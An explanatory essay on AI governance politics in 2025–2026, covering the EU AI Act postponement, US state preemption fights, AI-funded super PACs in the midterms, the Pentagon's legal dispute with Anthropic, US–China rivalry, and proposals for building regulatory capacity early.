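The European Union's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Providers of these systems must manage the risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amending law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

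The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025. It argued that companies didn't yet have the technical standards they needed to comply, that many countries hadn't appointed the authorities to enforce the rules, and that European companies needed lower costs. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of those companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first, but its November proposal included much of what they wanted.

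The missing standards were a real problem, since a company can't easily follow a rule that nobody has spelled out. But industry experts sit on the committees that write the standards, so companies had some influence over one of the reasons for the delay, even if they didn't stall on purpose.

This postponement is weak evidence of how governments treat distant catastrophes. The delayed rules address immediate harms, such as a faulty system rejecting an applicant, and the duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models are separate and began in August 2025. Fear of losing business to America and China explains the delay better than a long wait for the rules' benefits does. From December 2026, the same amending law also bans AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, which few companies would want to defend in public.

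### Washington and the states

Many AI companies want Congress to override state laws, arguing that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A national law could be stricter than the state laws it replaced, but overriding state laws without a replacement would leave mostly voluntary promises by companies.

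The federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises from companies. Under an executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency runs voluntary cybersecurity tests of new models. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary (MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026). Companies had kept only about half of their earlier promises to the White House, by Wang and colleagues' scoring, so the accord alone is unlikely to change much.

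If elections made governments neglect the risks of AI, they should be laxest when an election is close.

| Decision | Direction | Next election for those who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | Less caution | None as governor, because of term limits |
| SB 53, September 2025 | More caution | None as governor |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | More caution, but weaker than the legislature wanted | 11 months away |
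| EU postponement, July 2026 | Less caution | Nearly three years away, for the European Parliament |
| White House accord, September 2026 | More caution, if companies keep their word | Five weeks away, for Congress |

Five decisions are too few to establish a pattern, but these don't fit the expected one. An approaching election may even encourage caution when voters are worried about AI, though it may also encourage symbolic measures. A voluntary accord would suit a president who wanted credit before the midterms without slowing the industry. The summer's break-ins also made a response more urgent, so the timing alone doesn't establish the motive.

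### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and investors funded both sides of the argument in the November 2026 congressional elections, mainly through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The table's figures for money raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the rest come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

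| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules | Stricter rules |
| Main donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half of the money raised |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

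Many of Leading the Future's candidates held safe seats and would have won anyway, so its higher success rate doesn't show that it had more influence. The few contested races are more informative. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, and he lost a Democratic primary in New York in June. But Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so the side with less AI money won. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat with Public First's help, as did Manny Rutinel, who helped design Colorado's AI law.

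Committees linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, who lost even though Trump had carried the state by 18 points. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, describe her defeat as part of a national swing to the Democrats, many of whom campaigned against technology companies. A swing that large makes it hard to tell what the money achieved in any single race.

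Both networks mostly avoided the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept that found only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Primaries have fewer voters and less news coverage, so money may have more influence there. *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News) reports that Leading the Future concentrated on primaries partly to influence candidates' views on AI.

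This spending didn't always work. The network spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and then backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Another of its main beneficiaries, Ben McAdams of Utah, wants federal guardrails. One donor, Brockman, cancelled a planned gift of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested over the Bores race, a case in which people without formal authority changed a leader's decision.

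Election results and spending records also don't show the most worrying kind of influence, such as a legislator dropping a bill after watching Bores lose. Blocking a federal law takes fewer allies than passing one, which usually requires 60 of the 100 senators, a majority of the House and the president's signature. The best test of the money's influence will be how the new Congress votes, especially on overriding state laws.

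Olson's argument implies that a few companies would organise more effectively than a large public. The companies did organise, but against one another. Anthropic's donations don't show whether it sincerely wants stricter rules or would gain from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. NDTV Profit describes both networks as promoters of AI, so neither spent money on behalf of voters who want much less AI.

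### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its Claude models tests the assumption that companies hold the power. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts:

1. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. They accepted terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.
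2. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, and that the law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance.
3. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.
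4. Anthropic refused in public on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

Anthropic feared that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted the company because they were worried about dealing with it.

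The court blocked the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's written case was a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't alter or disable a model after delivering it, or see what the military asked the model. The court also thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of such interference, because a Pentagon official had written "we are very close here" about a contract the day after the formal designation, and agencies later discussed using Mythos.

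Anthropic lost a parallel case under a different law. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Pentagon could treat the company as a supply chain risk, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design a future Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered legitimate. Anthropic's good intentions made no difference because the definition of a supply chain risk depended on the company's actions, not its motives. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the Pentagon's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

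The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but it doesn't ban Claude across the government. Vincent (2026) reported that by then the Pentagon was already close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) expects the court to grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In mid-November, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

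A government can therefore do serious damage to an AI company even when it knows less about the technology. Two of the appeals judges treated their inability to see inside the model as a reason to support the Pentagon. A buyer that doesn't understand a product can still refuse it, like the principal in Aghion and Tirole's footnote who approves nothing until the agent has ruled out harm. Competition among suppliers also strengthened the Pentagon's position. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

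But the government's power had limits. Courts restrained the government, and it still wanted Anthropic's best model. The dispute also didn't stop the company from listing its shares in November.

The government used its power to remove safety restrictions. Whether government control of AI companies brings more caution depends on what the government wants, though supporters of such control often assume that it would. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use immediately, while Anthropic risked near-term revenue to keep its limits. Pentagon officials may have sincerely believed that existing law was enough protection. Yet OpenAI says that its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If those terms are really similar to Anthropic's, the limits alone don't explain why the government punished Anthropic, which supports the California court's conclusion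 that it did so because of Anthropic's public criticism.

### China, growth and doubt

Fear of China is the reason American politicians most often give for avoiding strict rules. It is a good argument against rules that would end the United States' lead, but many safety rules would use up only a small part of that lead, and publishing a safety plan would use up almost none. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would spend six more weeks on each new model before a major stage of training, at least until January. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to 12 months behind, according to *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026). One six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of that lead, though repeated delays could add up.

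Rivalry between the United States and China also gives both governments a reason to exchange information. In September the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security strategy, has urged American negotiators to consider what information they can expect in return for what they share. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is easier to sustain when each side can see what the other is doing, but neither wants to be the only one to reveal what it is doing.

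The fear of losing present benefits is consistent with the European delay and part of Newsom's veto message. Data centres, tax revenue and company headquarters are visible now, and a government that drives them away will face complaints before the next election. Trying to keep them could be short-termism, but a patient government would also want to keep an industry it expected to grow for decades.

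If governments were acting out of honest doubt about the risk of AI, we would expect them to seek more information about it, especially when they could get it easily. Newsom did this when he commissioned a study and then signed a disclosure law. The federal government did the opposite in 2025, when it stopped requiring developers to report their safety tests. Being unsure about the danger is a poor reason to give up information about it. Opponents of reporting rules could reply that such rules tend to lead to stricter ones, but that is a worry about what future governments will do, not about the risk itself.

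### Building powers before they are needed

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock propose a middle course between strict rules now and no rules at all. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should build the ability to regulate AI while they are still unsure whether they will need it. They make five assumptions:

- AI could transform society within about ten years.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially under sensible rules.
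- Nobody yet knows how or when it will arrive, or how best to govern it.
- Its military importance will eventually make some regulation necessary.
- Competent institutions take a long time to build.

They therefore want governments to require reports from developers, protect whistleblowers, learn to test models before release, share information with allies and write legal definitions that officials can update quickly. They expect taxpayers to pay most of the cost and AI companies to pay very little.

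As a rough illustration, suppose a testing agency takes three years to build and costs $1 billion a year, and there is a 10% chance that in five years AI will start doing $200 billion of damage a year, which the agency could stop. A government that starts building only when the damage begins suffers three years of it, or $600 billion. Building early therefore saves $60 billion on average and costs $5 billion over the five years. At a discount rate of 15%, the expected saving is still about $26 billion, so ordinary impatience would not be enough reason to reject the plan. A minister could reject it if they put the chance of damage at 0.5%, which would reduce the expected saving to $3 billion, less than the agency's cost, or if they ignored everything that happened after they left office.

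People who think the danger is close can object that preparing to act is not the same as acting, and that companies would keep racing in the meantime. Kim argues that when governments wait, whoever is already acting decides how the technology develops. She wants governments to set the terms for using AI now, as they did for genetically modified crops in the 1990s, when they decided who had to demonstrate that a crop was safe before it could be sold. Winter and Bullock reply to this kind of argument that strict early rules could drive development abroad or regulate the wrong thing. But they also claim that almost anything that slightly improves the odds of a good outcome would be worth its cost. If so, rules that burden companies are justified too.

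Officials could also misuse flexible powers. One administration used the Defense Production Act to demand safety reports, and the next threatened to use it to force a company to drop its safety limits. If a law gave an agency broad discretion over AI companies, courts would need to be able to review the agency's decisions quickly, but Anthropic waited six months for a final ruling from the first court that heard its case.

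A later government can also reverse an earlier one's policies, as Trump did with Biden's reporting rules. Canada's pension reform lasted partly because no single government could undo it. State AI laws have some of the same protection because repealing them all would take several legislatures, though Congress could override them all at once.
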